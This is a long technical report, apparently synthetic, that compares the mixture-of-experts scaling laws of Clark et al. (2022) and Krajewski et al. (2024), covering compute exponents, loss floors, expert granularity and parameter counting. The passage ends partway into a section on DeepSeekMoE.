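# Does mixture-of-experts improve scaling exponents? Clark et al. (2022) and Krajewski et al. (2024)

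## What would it mean for mixture-of-experts to improve a scaling exponent?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each piece of input passes through only a few of them. The idea dates from the early 1990s. Researchers adopted it for language models because it lets a model store more parameters (trained numbers) without a matching increase in the arithmetic it does for each token (a word or word fragment). For the same training compute, an MoE model usually reaches a lower loss (average error in predicting the next token) than a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

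Clark and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in 2022 that this lead shrinks as models grow, while Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, concluded that it widens. Both groups argued from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many small training runs and then extended to larger ones. Much of the dispute depends on what the exponents in those formulas measure.

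### Experts, routers and two ways of counting parameters

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters. An MoE model replaces some or all of them, each with a router and a set of experts. Each expert is typically a feed-forward network of the original size.

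The router is a small matrix. In the common version, described in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025), multiplying a token's vector by this matrix gives one score per expert. The model keeps the k highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to one. It then runs the token through those k experts only and takes the weighted sum of their outputs. Without a correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, an extra penalty during training that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly. The design is now standard in leading models, which can store many more parameters than they use per token. Google's DiffusionGemma, for example, stores 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8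 billion per token, according to NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026).

The larger of those figures is the model's total parameters, N_tot, and the smaller is its active parameters, N_act. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for both that show why they differ. In the paper's models, each block has 4 units of attention parameters and 9 units of feed-forward parameters, where a unit is the square of the model's width. With E full-size experts, a block stores 4 + 9E units, but a token routed to one expert still uses only 13. One of the models has 321 million active parameters. Its total is also 321 million with a single expert, which makes it an ordinary dense model, but rises to 5.0 billion with 32 experts.

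Training compute hardly notices the difference. Each token costs about six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per active parameter, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass that computes the corrections, so

C = 6 × N_act × D

where D is the number of training tokens. On 16 billion tokens, both versions of the 321-million model cost about 3 × 10^19 FLOPs. The router adds something, but in this example its matrix is about a third of one percent the size of a single expert. (Memory is another matter, since the hardware has to hold all 5.0 billion parameters.)

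### From the scaling law to an exponent for compute

The usual starting point is the form that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to a family of dense models, known as the Chinchilla law:

L = floor + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss and N is the size of the model. The second term is the penalty for having too small a model, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. The floor is the loss that remains when model size and data are both unlimited. It exists because text is unpredictable, and no model can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The reducible loss is the part of the loss above the floor.

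Someone with a fixed compute budget has to split it. A larger model leaves fewer tokens to train on, and the best split, called compute-optimal training, comes from a short calculation. Take N to be N_act, substitute D = C/(6N) into the law, and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The result is

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

so at the best split the two penalties stay in a constant ratio whatever the budget. Combining this with N × D = C/6 shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either back into its own penalty term gives

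L = floor + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β)

The same relation is easier to read as 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β. The compute exponent γ is always smaller than both α and β, and it is half their value when they are equal. An architecture can therefore have a worse α than its rival and still have a better γ, provided its β is sufficiently better.

### Exponent and constant factor

The constant factor K sets the height of the reducible loss curve, and the exponent γ sets how steeply it falls. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line. Changing K moves the line up or down, and changing γ changes its slope.

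The practical way to compare two architectures is the compute multiplier: the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, a study from the Ling Team at Ant Group, call the same ratio efficiency leverage. If the two architectures share a floor, setting their reducible losses equal gives

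multiplier = (K_dense/K_MoE)^(1/γ_dense) × C^(γ_MoE/γ_dense − 1)

where C is the compute spent on the MoE model.

Suppose first that both exponents are 0.063 and that the MoE model's reducible loss is 10 percent lower at every compute budget. The power of C is then zero, so the multiplier is always (1/0.9)^(1/0.063), or about 5.3. It is this large because the curves are so flat that a dense model needs 5.3 times as much compute to lower its reducible loss by 10 percent. Now suppose the MoE exponent is 0.067 instead, with both losses at 10^20 FLOPs unchanged. The multiplier still starts at 5.3 but grows as C^0.063, reaching about 7.1 at 10^22 FLOPs and 11 at 10^25, so it roughly doubles over a 100,000-fold rise in compute.

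An improved exponent means that second case, a saving that keeps growing for as long as the law holds. The improvement is also hard to see in the losses. Over the 100,000-fold rise, the MoE model's advantage in reducible loss grows from 10 to 14 percent. Most sets of experiments cover a much narrower range, and over a hundredfold range the difference in exponents accounts for less than 2 percent of the reducible loss.

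In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) cite the Muon optimizer as a change in the constant. With suitable settings, it is about 40 percent more compute-efficient than the standard AdamW optimizer across scales. Their own method, which deepens a transformer partway through training, had a multiplier of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOPs and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project 2.7 at 10^25. A better exponent would produce this kind of growth, although the last figure is an extrapolation.

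Chen and colleagues present their result as a departure from the conventional wisdom that architecture generally changes only constants. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) likewise cites several studies that found little change in exponents across architectures or optimizers, but it treats the question as open. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same view. It derives error bounds whose exponents depend on the smoothness of the function to be learned and the effective dimension of the data, neither of which routing changes. When size is measured in active parameters, the exponents match those of dense models, and routing adds only a logarithmic term. But these are worst-case bounds, and the paper's own small experiments did better than the bounds. With four experts active, going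 from 16 experts to 64 cut the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. A lower loss at one scale does not establish a better exponent, but it does show that the bound misses something that matters in practice.

### Three exponents under one name

"The scaling exponent" can refer to any of three quantities. α describes how fast the loss falls as the model grows on a fixed amount of data, β how fast it falls as data grows for a model of fixed size, and γ how fast it falls with compute when size and data grow together in the best proportion. Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, so their law concerns α. Krajewski and colleagues let data vary and drew their main conclusion about γ.

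Holding data fixed also changes the shape of the curve. The term B/D^β becomes a constant, so as the model grows, its loss approaches floor + B/D^β, an apparent floor that no increase in size can lower. A large model trained this way has too little data for its size, so its loss is weak evidence of how the same architecture would perform with enough tokens.

The exponents can move in opposite directions, as they do in the joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, who trained more than 280 dense and MoE models and let both exponents depend on the number of experts. Going from one expert to 32, the fitted α falls from 0.182 to 0.156, so the dense model catches up as size grows on fixed data. The fitted β rises from 0.197 to 0.265, so the MoE model pulls ahead as data grows at fixed size. With these values, the formula for γ gives 0.094 for the dense model and 0.098 for the MoE model, a gain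 of about 4 percent. The same fit could therefore be cited as evidence that MoE worsens the exponent (α), improves it a great deal (β), or improves it slightly (γ). The group chose the formula with both earlier findings in mind, so its agreement with them is not wholly independent, but the formula would have allowed either sign.

### Why exponents from different papers do not line up

We can't tell whether MoE improves γ by comparing values across papers, as the dense values alone show. Each γ in the table is computed from that study's fitted α and β.

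| Fit to dense transformers | Floor | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.063 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1.36 | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.094 |
| Chinchilla runs, refitted by Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | 1.82 | 0.347 | 0.367 | 0.178 |

These are all ordinary dense transformers, yet the largest γ is nearly three times the smallest. The exponent rises with the floor, as the arithmetic of the fit would predict. Suppose the loss falls from 2.8 to 2.3 when compute rises a hundredfold. If the floor is 1.8, the reducible loss has halved, from 1.0 to 0.5, and γ is 0.15. If the floor is assumed to be zero, the same two measurements give 0.04. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving the floor out of a fit to six Pythia models changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. Part of the spread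 in the table may be genuine, because the studies used different text, and some text is harder to predict.

The data also constrain the floor poorly. *Skaling* (2026) describes it as only weakly identified, with the other coefficients shifting to compensate for any error in it. The fitting method matters too. When Barkeshli and colleagues replaced the Chinchilla formula with a neural-network fit to the same runs, γ went from 0.178 to 0.16, a change of about 10 percent. That is larger than the difference of about 6 percent between 0.063 and 0.067, which is enough to double the multiplier in the example above.

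Comparisons within one study are more reliable because both architectures use the same text and fitting procedure. Krajewski et al. and Ludziejewski et al. also give dense and MoE models the same loss floor, reasoning that the entropy of text cannot depend on the model predicting it. This assumption matters because if the MoE floor were even slightly lower, dense models could never reach the best MoE losses, and the multiplier would grow without limit whatever the exponents were. Tian et al. fit a power law without a floor, so their exponents are not directly comparable with those from fits that include one.

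Even a careful comparison within one study can leave wide margins of error. *SMELT* (2026) compares two kinds of MoE model, one of which runs its middle layers twice, and fits γ separately for each, getting 0.237 and 0.250. The fitted floors differ by 0.005, less than the error of either fit, and *SMELT* treats that difference as noise. For the sparsest models, the steeper curve reduces compute by 6.8 percent at 10^20 FLOPs and 14.7 percent at 10^21. At 10^22, one step beyond the measured range, the estimated saving is 19.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 0 to 51 percent.

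The fitted exponent α also depends on how parameters are counted. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) altered the model sizes in the Chinchilla data and refitted the law. Multiplying every size by the same number changed A but barely changed α. Adding the same number to every size gave values of α from 0.199 to 0.481, depending on the number added. Such an addition is roughly the difference between counting the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and leaving them out.

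For MoE models, N can mean active parameters (N_act) or total parameters (N_tot). If the number of experts is constant and embeddings are excluded, total parameters are a fixed multiple of active ones, so the choice changes A but not α. With embeddings included, the multiple changes with model size. Among the 32-expert models of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the smallest has 8 times as many total parameters as active ones, and the largest has nearly 16 times as many. Active size grows about fourfold across that range and total size about 7.5-fold, so α would be roughly 30 percent lower if measured in total parameters than in active parameters, for the same runs. Clark and colleagues use N for active parameters. Krajewski and colleagues use N for total parameters without embeddings, and keep the expansion rate, the size of an MoE layer relative to the layer it replaces, at 64 throughout.

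## Why did Clark et al. find that the benefit shrinks as models grow?

Before 2022, most of the evidence on MoE language models came from comparing one MoE model with one dense model. The best-known comparisons are in *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021). Earlier designs usually sent each token to two or more experts, because researchers thought a router needed at least two to compare in order to learn. The Switch Transformer sends each token to one expert (top-1 routing), which reduces computation and communication between chips, and it still trained well. The Google team built it from T5, a family of dense transformers trained to fill in gaps in text.

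The reported speed-ups of 7x over T5-Base, 2.5x over T5-Large and 4x over T5-XXL can't be read as a trend with model size, because each comes from a different kind of comparison. The 7x speed-up is for a 64-expert model that does the same amount of computation per token as T5-Base. The 2.5x speed-up is for an MoE model of that same small size over T5-Large, which does 3.5 times as much computation per token. The 4x speed-up is for an MoE model with 2,048 experts and 1.6 trillion total parameters, which does only about a seventh of T5-XXL's computation per sequence.

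Fedus and colleagues also trained three pairs in which the dense and MoE models do equal computation. Their losses after 500,000 training steps were:

| Size | Experts in MoE model | Dense loss | MoE loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 128 | 1.556 | 1.306 | 0.250 |
| Large | 128 | 1.350 | 1.177 | 0.173 |
| XXL | 64 | 1.095 | 1.008 | 0.087 |

The gap in loss between the MoE and dense models shrinks by almost two thirds. Some of that is an artefact, since the XXL MoE model has half as many experts as the smaller ones, and the dense model it is compared with trained on an easier version of the text, with duplicated passages left in. A smaller gap in loss also doesn't have to mean a smaller compute multiplier, because dense models improve more slowly as they grow, so each hundredth of a point takes more compute. Interpolating between the three dense losses suggests that a dense model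 would need about 5 times T5-Base's compute to match the Base MoE model, and about 6 times T5-Large's to match the Large one. The third pair can't be measured this way because there is no dense model above T5-XXL. Two rough estimates can't establish that the multiplier is rising, but they do show that the shrinking gap is poor evidence that it is falling.

Artetxe and colleagues (2021) compared dense models with 512-expert MoE models and found that the performance gap narrowed at scale. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, describe that study as consistent with their own results and note that routing helped more on some tasks than on others. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, report that Artetxe et al.'s MoE models had their clearest advantage on text resembling their training data.

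### 168 models trained on the same number of tokens

Clark et al. varied both model size and the number of experts to separate their effects. They trained six dense models, with 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters, and then MoE versions of each with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 experts. They trained the MoE versions with each of three routing methods, which makes 168 models in all, including the dense ones. The largest had about 200 billion total parameters. Every second feed-forward layer had experts, each expert was as large as the layer it replaced, and each token went to one expert. The expansion rate E is therefore the number of experts.

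The routing methods differ a lot. S-BASE has a learned router like the Switch Transformer's and reassigns tokens so that every expert gets a roughly equal share. RL-R trains the router by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. HASH has no learned router. It divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to pick the expert.

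Clark et al. trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. Routing lowered the loss at every size and with all three methods, even HASH, but the improvement shrank as the models grew.

### How the law is built

The starting point is a power law for dense models. Using base-10 logarithms,

log L = d − a log N_act

with a = 0.078, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020. There is no loss floor in this formula. At any one model size, the loss also falls roughly as a power of the number of experts, so the simplest combined law is

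log L = d − a log N_act − b log E

In this separable law, model size and the number of experts contribute separate terms, so doubling the number of experts lowers the loss by the same percentage in a small model as in a large one.

The measurements contradict the separable law. When Clark and colleagues fitted b separately at each size for S-BASE, they got 0.035 at 15 million active parameters, 0.029 at 130 million and 0.019 at 1.3 billion. Doubling the experts lowered the loss by about 2.4 percent in the smallest models but only 1.3 percent in the largest. For RL-R and HASH, b fell by about half over the same range. The separable law missed some losses by more than 0.2, mostly by predicting losses that were too low for large models with many experts.

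Since b falls roughly in a straight line against log N_act, the natural repair is to add a term that multiplies the two logarithms:

log L = d − a log N_act − b log E + c log N_act log E

For S-BASE, the fitted values are a = 0.079, b = 0.088, c = 0.007 and d = 1.072. All four are positive because the signs are written separately. A positive c means each extra expert helps less in a larger model. Including the c term cut the error on held-out models by 25 to 37 percent, depending on the routing method.

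The same term also lowers α, the exponent for model size, so in this law MoE makes that exponent worse. Collecting everything that multiplies log N_act gives an exponent of a − c log E, which is 0.079 for a dense model, 0.066 with 64 experts and 0.060 with 512. Separate fits to the 64-expert and 512-expert models gave the same two values, so the decline does not depend on fitting all the runs with one formula.

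The last refinement deals with very small and very large numbers of experts, where the losses bend away from a straight line. The final law replaces E with a saturating version, Ê:

1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + s) + 1/E_max, where s = 1/(1/E_start − 1/E_max)

Ê equals E_start for a dense model and approaches E_max as the number of experts grows. With the S-BASE values E_start = 1.85 and E_max = 314, 64 experts count as about 54, and 512 count as about 195. This adjustment barely improves the fit, lowering the S-BASE error from 0.0060 to 0.0058. It matters more for extrapolation, because without a ceiling a small model with enough experts could match a dense model of any size.

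Using one expert per token, or giving experts to only half of the feed-forward layers, doesn't seem to have caused much of the decline. Clark and colleagues tried one, two and four experts per token, and put experts in a quarter, half or all of the feed-forward layers. When they rewrote the law in terms of compute per token and total parameters, one set of coefficients described nearly all of these variants. They did not vary the size of the experts.

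### What the law predicts for larger models

An MoE model's effective parameter count is the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal in the version without saturation gives

log(effective size / N_act) = log E × (b − c log N_act) / a

Take 64 experts and 100 million active parameters. Then log E is 1.806 and log N_act is 8, so the right-hand side is 1.806 × (0.088 − 0.056) / 0.079, or 0.73. The effective size is 10^0.73, or about 5.4, times the active size. Repeating this for larger models gives:

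| Active parameters | Effective size with 64 experts | Ratio | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 540 million | 5.4 | 12% |
| 1 billion | 3.7 billion | 3.7 | 10% |
| 10 billion | 26 billion | 2.6 | 7% |
| 100 billion | 180 billion | 1.8 | 4% |

Both models train on the same 130 billion tokens, so the ratio is also the compute multiplier at that token count. The ratio falls by about 30 percent with each tenfold increase in model size. The saturating version of the law gives somewhat lower ratios, about 4.6 and 3.1 for the first two rows, which also fall as models grow.

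These figures also depend on the text used to measure the loss. For a model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts, Clark and colleagues give an effective size of 370 million parameters on their validation text. The effective size is 284 million on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and 535 million on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

The missing floor is a bigger problem. The largest dense model in the sweep had 1.3 billion parameters, so the claim that a 1-billion-parameter MoE model matches a 3.7-billion-parameter dense model already relies on extrapolating the dense line beyond the data. If dense losses flatten as they approach a floor, a dense model would need more than 3.7 billion parameters to match the MoE model, and the ratio would be higher.

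A loss floor can make a constant advantage look like a shrinking one. Suppose that an MoE model always matches a dense model five times its size, and that the apparent floor is 1.5. Suppose also that the dense model's reducible loss is 1.5 at 100 million parameters and falls with an exponent of 0.2. Between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, the dense loss falls from 3.00 to 2.45 and the MoE loss from 2.59 to 2.19. Fitting straight lines to the logarithms of loss and model size, as Clark et al. did, gives exponents of 0.089 for the dense model and 0.073 for the MoE model. That drop is about as large as the one they reported for 64 experts, even though the multiplier here is always five. Clark et al.'s dense losses did lie close to a straight line, which limits how much of the decline a floor can explain, but a floor could plausibly explain some of it.

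### The cutoff size

If the ratio keeps falling, it eventually reaches 1. In the formula for effective size this happens when b − c log N_act is zero, so

log N_cutoff = b/c

This cutoff size does not depend on the number of experts, so above it the law predicts no benefit from routing, whether there are 2 experts or 512. Clark and colleagues put the cutoff at 937 billion active parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for RL-R and 83 billion for HASH. The elevenfold difference comes entirely from how each method assigns tokens to experts, which suggests that some of the decline is a weakness of particular routers. They named a routing method with c close to zero as a goal for future work, since the benefit would not shrink if c were zero.

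The 937 billion figure looks more precise than it is. The paper reports three sets of S-BASE coefficients, from slightly different fits to the validation losses. Dividing the rounded b by the rounded c in each gives:

| S-BASE fit | b | c | b/c | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law with saturation | 0.108 | 0.009 | 12.0 | 1.0 trillion |
| Law without saturation | 0.088 | 0.007 | 12.6 | 3.7 trillion |
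| Fit used to compare tasks | 0.092 | 0.008 | 11.5 | 0.3 trillion |

Much of this spread comes from rounding. A c printed as 0.009 could be anything from 0.0085 to 0.0095, which alone allows cutoffs from about 0.2 to 5 trillion parameters. But the cutoff is also very sensitive to errors in the fit. Its logarithm is b/c, so a small error in b/c changes the cutoff by a large factor. Clark et al. warn that an error in the second decimal place of b can move the cutoff by orders of magnitude. The S-BASE cutoff is also 700 times the active size of their largest model, while their models span a range of only about 90-fold.

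In the one larger experiment they describe, they used RL-R to train a model with 7 billion active parameters and 64 experts. At 100 billion tokens, it clearly beat a dense model of the same size. Its batch size and some other settings differed from the main sweep, so they could not use the law to predict its loss. We can't tell from this result whether the benefit was shrinking, because routing should still help at 7 billion if the RL-R cutoff is 85 billion. The result is better evidence against a much lower cutoff. If b had been 0.01 smaller, the predicted cutoff would have been 9 billion, and routing should have made little difference to a model of this size.

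In slides for a conference talk, also titled *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, the group described the loss of effectiveness as "very slow" and said that the cutoff "isn't some fundamental limitation of routing". The paper recommends routing with 64 or 128 experts for any model of up to 1.3 billion active parameters, the range the group had tested.

### How the results depend on 130 billion tokens

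Clark and colleagues state that their coefficients are valid only for the number of tokens they used, and that they expect the cutoff to rise with more tokens. They found some direct evidence that training length matters in a side experiment with HASH, where they retrained their smallest models for both shorter and longer. Going from 130 billion tokens to about 520 billion lowered the loss of the 512-expert version of the 15-million-parameter model by 0.07, but that of the dense version by only 0.05. Results from one model size can't show whether longer training would slow the decline in benefit as models grow, but even the smallest models were still improving at 130 billion tokens.

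They also found that b changes during training and depends on how far the learning rate has decayed, so two sets of models trained on the same number of tokens can have different values of b. A cutoff calculated from b is therefore specific to both the training schedule and the amount of data.

With the total number of training tokens fixed, the 15-million-parameter models had roughly 8,000 tokens per active parameter, and the 1.3-billion-parameter models had 100. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained to test their scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), had 20. By that standard, even the largest models in the sweep had plenty of data for their active size, so the decline that Clark et al. measured began well before data became scarce relative to active parameters. But counting all the parameters they stored,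 the largest MoE models had less than one token per parameter.

At the S-BASE cutoff, 130 billion tokens would be about one token for every seven active parameters. That is less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's ratio, and nobody would choose to train a model that large on so little text. Within months, Hoffmann et al., who included Clark, wrote that the fixed token count was "potentially underestimating the improvements of branching" (the gains from adding experts).

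## Why did Krajewski et al. find that the benefit widens?

Krajewski et al. objected that Clark et al. trained every model on 130 billion tokens, too few for the largest ones, and used only full-size experts, a standard choice that nobody had shown to be the best. When they varied both, they reached the opposite conclusion, that MoE's advantage over dense models grows with scale. They estimated that a compute-optimal MoE model trained with 10^20 FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this factor exceeds 40 at 10^25 FLOPs.

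### Smaller experts, and more of them

Granularity, G, is the size of the ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the size of one expert. Suppose a layer has 64 full-size experts and sends each token to one of them. At G = 8, the layer has 512 experts, each an eighth of the size, and sends each token to eight. Total and active parameters stay the same, but the router can now choose a combination of experts for each token. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same idea at about the same time and gives an example of how fast the number of combinations grows. With 16 experts and two per token, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four gives 64 experts, eight per token and about 4.4 billion combinations.

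Increasing the granularity G requires more computation for routing. Krajewski et al. count 72d² FLOPs per token for attention and experts in a block of width d, and another 14 × d × E × G for routing. Six of those 14 operations are for the router's matrix, and the other eight are for moving tokens to their experts and back. With E = 64, routing therefore adds about 12.4 × G/d as a fraction of the FLOPs for attention and experts. At G = 16, that is 78 percent extra for a model of width 256, but only 5 percent for one of width 4,096.

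Larger models can therefore benefit from finer experts. In Krajewski et al.'s calculations, the best G rises from 8 at 100 million active parameters to 64 at 300 billion, although Tian et al. later found an optimum of about 12 across a wide range of compute budgets. FLOP counts also omit some practical overhead. When Krajewski et al. timed a small model on real hardware, it reached a given loss soonest with G = 8, and at G = 16 the extra routing outweighed the gain.

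### The experiments and the fitted law

Krajewski et al. trained over 100 models on C4, a large collection of web text. The MoE models had 3 million to 85 million active parameters, E = 64, and G of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Training lengths ran from 16 billion to 130 billion tokens. The dense models covered the same range of sizes, so the largest had only 85 million parameters, and none trained on more than 66 billion tokens.

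The law they fitted extends the Chinchilla formula:

L = floor + (g/G^κ + a)/N_tot^α + b/D^β

Krajewski et al. write the exponent of G as γ, but this report uses κ to avoid confusion with the compute exponent. The dense law has the same form without the g term.

| Fit | Floor | a | α | b | β | g | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE, E = 64 | 0.47 | 18.1 | 0.115 | 30.8 | 0.147 | 2.1 | 0.58 |
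| Dense | 0.47 | 16.3 | 0.126 | 26.7 | 0.127 | – | – |

In these models N_tot is 43 times N_act, and the two are easy to confuse. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), for example, describes the N in this law as active parameters. Putting N_act into the formula without changing the coefficients would make the size term about 54 percent too large.

The fit has a typical error of 0.015 in loss. Krajewski et al. also refitted the MoE law without the 20 percent of models that had the lowest losses, then predicted those models' losses with a typical error of 0.019. That is a reasonable test of short extrapolations, but the headline figures depend on very long ones. The largest runs used about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs. An MoE model trained with 10^20 FLOPs uses five times as much compute as those runs, and the dense model it is predicted to match uses 100 times as much. For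 an MoE model at 10^25 FLOPs, the factors are about 500,000 and 20 million.

The runs were also far from compute-optimal. Under the law, the compute-optimal amount of data for a model with 1 billion active parameters is 29 billion tokens, or 29 tokens per active parameter. Every MoE run with E = 64 used more than 300 tokens per active parameter, and every dense run used more than 180. The compute-optimal models in the headline comparison therefore differ from the measured ones in both size and tokens per active parameter.

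### Granularity changes only the constant

Smaller experts can't improve the exponent in this law, because Krajewski and colleagues assumed that α does not depend on G. They also left G out of the data term, because they observed that longer training lowered the loss by almost the same amount at every granularity. G therefore affects only the coefficient of the size term, which is 20.2 at G = 1 and falls towards 18.1 as G grows, so even infinitely fine experts would cut the size term by only about a tenth.

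A tenth still matters because the loss falls so slowly with size. With infinitely fine experts and no routing compute, an MoE model could reach the same loss on the same tokens with 2.6 times fewer parameters than one with full-size experts, and so 2.6 times less compute. At G = 16 the factor is 2.1, or about 1.9 after including routing compute at a budget of 10^20 FLOPs. At that budget, the coefficients imply that an MoE model needs about 11 times less compute than a dense model with full-size experts, and about 21 times less with G = 16. The objection about expert size therefore accounts for roughly a factor of two, and most of the saving is present even with full-size experts.

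### Where the widening comes from

The published, rounded coefficients give savings of about 21-fold at 10^20 FLOPs and 32-fold at 10^25, a 1.5-fold increase. Rounding could explain why the second figure is below 40. Finer experts contribute a factor of about 1.1 to the increase, and the falling share of compute used for routing contributes a little less. The largest factor, 1.26, comes from the difference between the MoE and dense exponents, which Krajewski et al. fitted separately.

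The difference is small. Using γ = αβ/(α+β), the compute exponents are:

| Fit | α | β | γ | Effect of exponents on the saving, 10^20 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.0632 | – |
| MoE, E = 64 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.0645 | × 1.26 |
| MoE, E = 64, without the best 20% of models | 0.114 | 0.140 | 0.0628 | × 0.93 |
| MoE, E = 16 | 0.124 | 0.169 | 0.0715 | × 4.5 |

The MoE model has the worse α and the better β, and these differences nearly cancel. The third row comes from the group's own validation check, which refitted the formula without a fifth of the MoE runs. They describe the refitted formula as almost unchanged, which is fair for predicting losses, but the change is enough to put the MoE exponent below the dense one. With the refitted coefficients, the saving barely grows, from about 18-fold at 10^20 to 20-fold at 10^25. This comparison isn't fully fair, since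 the group did not refit the dense law in the same way. Still, leaving out a fifth of the MoE runs should not change which exponent is larger, as it does here.

The E = 16 fit is hard to believe, although it appears much more favorable to MoE. It predicts a lower loss at 10^25 FLOPs than the E = 64 fit does, which would mean that a model does better with a quarter of the experts. The group trained fewer models with E = 16, for shorter times, and reports wider uncertainty for them. More likely, the exponents are too uncertain to support extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

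All three MoE fits show a large saving, roughly 10- to 20-fold at 10^20 FLOPs. Some of that saving may come from tuning, because every run used the same peak learning rate, 0.0002. *Improving Performance of Mixture of Experts Large Language Models* (Ludziejewski, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the group, includes a rule for the best learning rate, fitted to later experiments. For 85 million active parameters, the rule gives about 0.0017 for a dense model and 0.0006 for one with 64 experts. If it applies to the 2024 runs, the learning rate was too low for both kinds of model, and further from the best value for the dense models. The later experiments used different text, smaller batches and at most 32 experts, so this comparison is a reason for caution but doesn't measure the bias.

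### Does undertraining explain Clark et al.'s result?

Krajewski et al. also explain why Clark et al. predicted that dense models would eventually win. They argue that MoE models need longer training to become competitive. If models grow while the number of tokens stays fixed, both kinds end up badly undertrained, and at some size the dense model overtakes the MoE model. Dense models never overtake MoE models when training is compute-optimal.

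We can test this with the published coefficients. The table shows both laws evaluated at 130 billion tokens, with G = 1 to match Clark et al.'s full-size experts and the same number of active parameters in each pair.

| Active parameters | Dense loss | MoE loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.70 | 2.39 | 0.31 |
| 100 billion | 2.18 | 1.90 | 0.28 |
| 1 trillion | 2.01 | 1.73 | 0.27 |

The MoE model stays well ahead even at a trillion active parameters and about 130 billion training tokens. Making the dense model larger doesn't let it catch up, because its data term is 0.32 worse at that token count and its size term is never more than 0.05 better. These fits also give little support to the claim that MoE models need longer training, since the MoE data term is lower for any run longer than about 1,300 tokens, and a single training batch had half a million.

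Krajewski et al. published a later version at ICML 2024 (usually cited as Ludziejewski et al., because the order of authors changed) that keeps the same coefficients and adds an appendix on this point. There they accept that Clark et al.'s experiments and extrapolations may be valid for a fixed number of tokens. They list the sizes at which dense models should overtake mixture-of-experts models: 251 billion parameters for 10 billion tokens, 1.9 trillion for 130 billion tokens, and 10 trillion for 1 trillion tokens.

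These crossing points appear to come from confusing total parameters with active ones. The equation in the appendix uses the same N in both laws, and in the MoE law N means total parameters. It therefore compares a dense model with an MoE model that stores the same number of parameters but uses only a forty-third of them on each token. Solving it with G = 1 reproduces all three published values. In this comparison, the dense model is ahead below 1.9 trillion parameters and the MoE model is ahead above, which is the reverse of what the appendix describes. Ludziejewski reprints the table unchanged in the thesis.

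The two studies therefore disagree even about models trained on the same 130 billion tokens. With 64 full-size experts, Clark et al.'s ratio of effective to active size falls from 5.4 at 100 million active parameters to 2.6 at 10 billion. With the 2024 coefficients, the ratio rises from about 7 to about 22. It rises because, at 130 billion tokens, the dense law has a higher apparent loss floor (1.51) than the MoE law (1.19). As the MoE loss approaches 1.51, the size of the dense model needed to match it grows without limit.

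Clark et al. have better evidence on this quantity. They trained dense models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on 130 billion tokens, whereas the 2024 dense law is extrapolated from 85 million parameters and 66 billion tokens. This does not support the prediction that MoE will stop helping at some size, because that prediction still depends on fixed-length training. But changing the amount of data is not enough to reconcile the two laws.

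### DeepSeekMoE at 16 and 145 billion parameters

Larger models provide some evidence about expert size. Dai and colleagues at DeepSeek combined small experts with shared experts, which process every token whatever the router chooses. The idea is that many tokens need the same knowledge, and if a shared expert holds it, the other experts don't each have to learn it.

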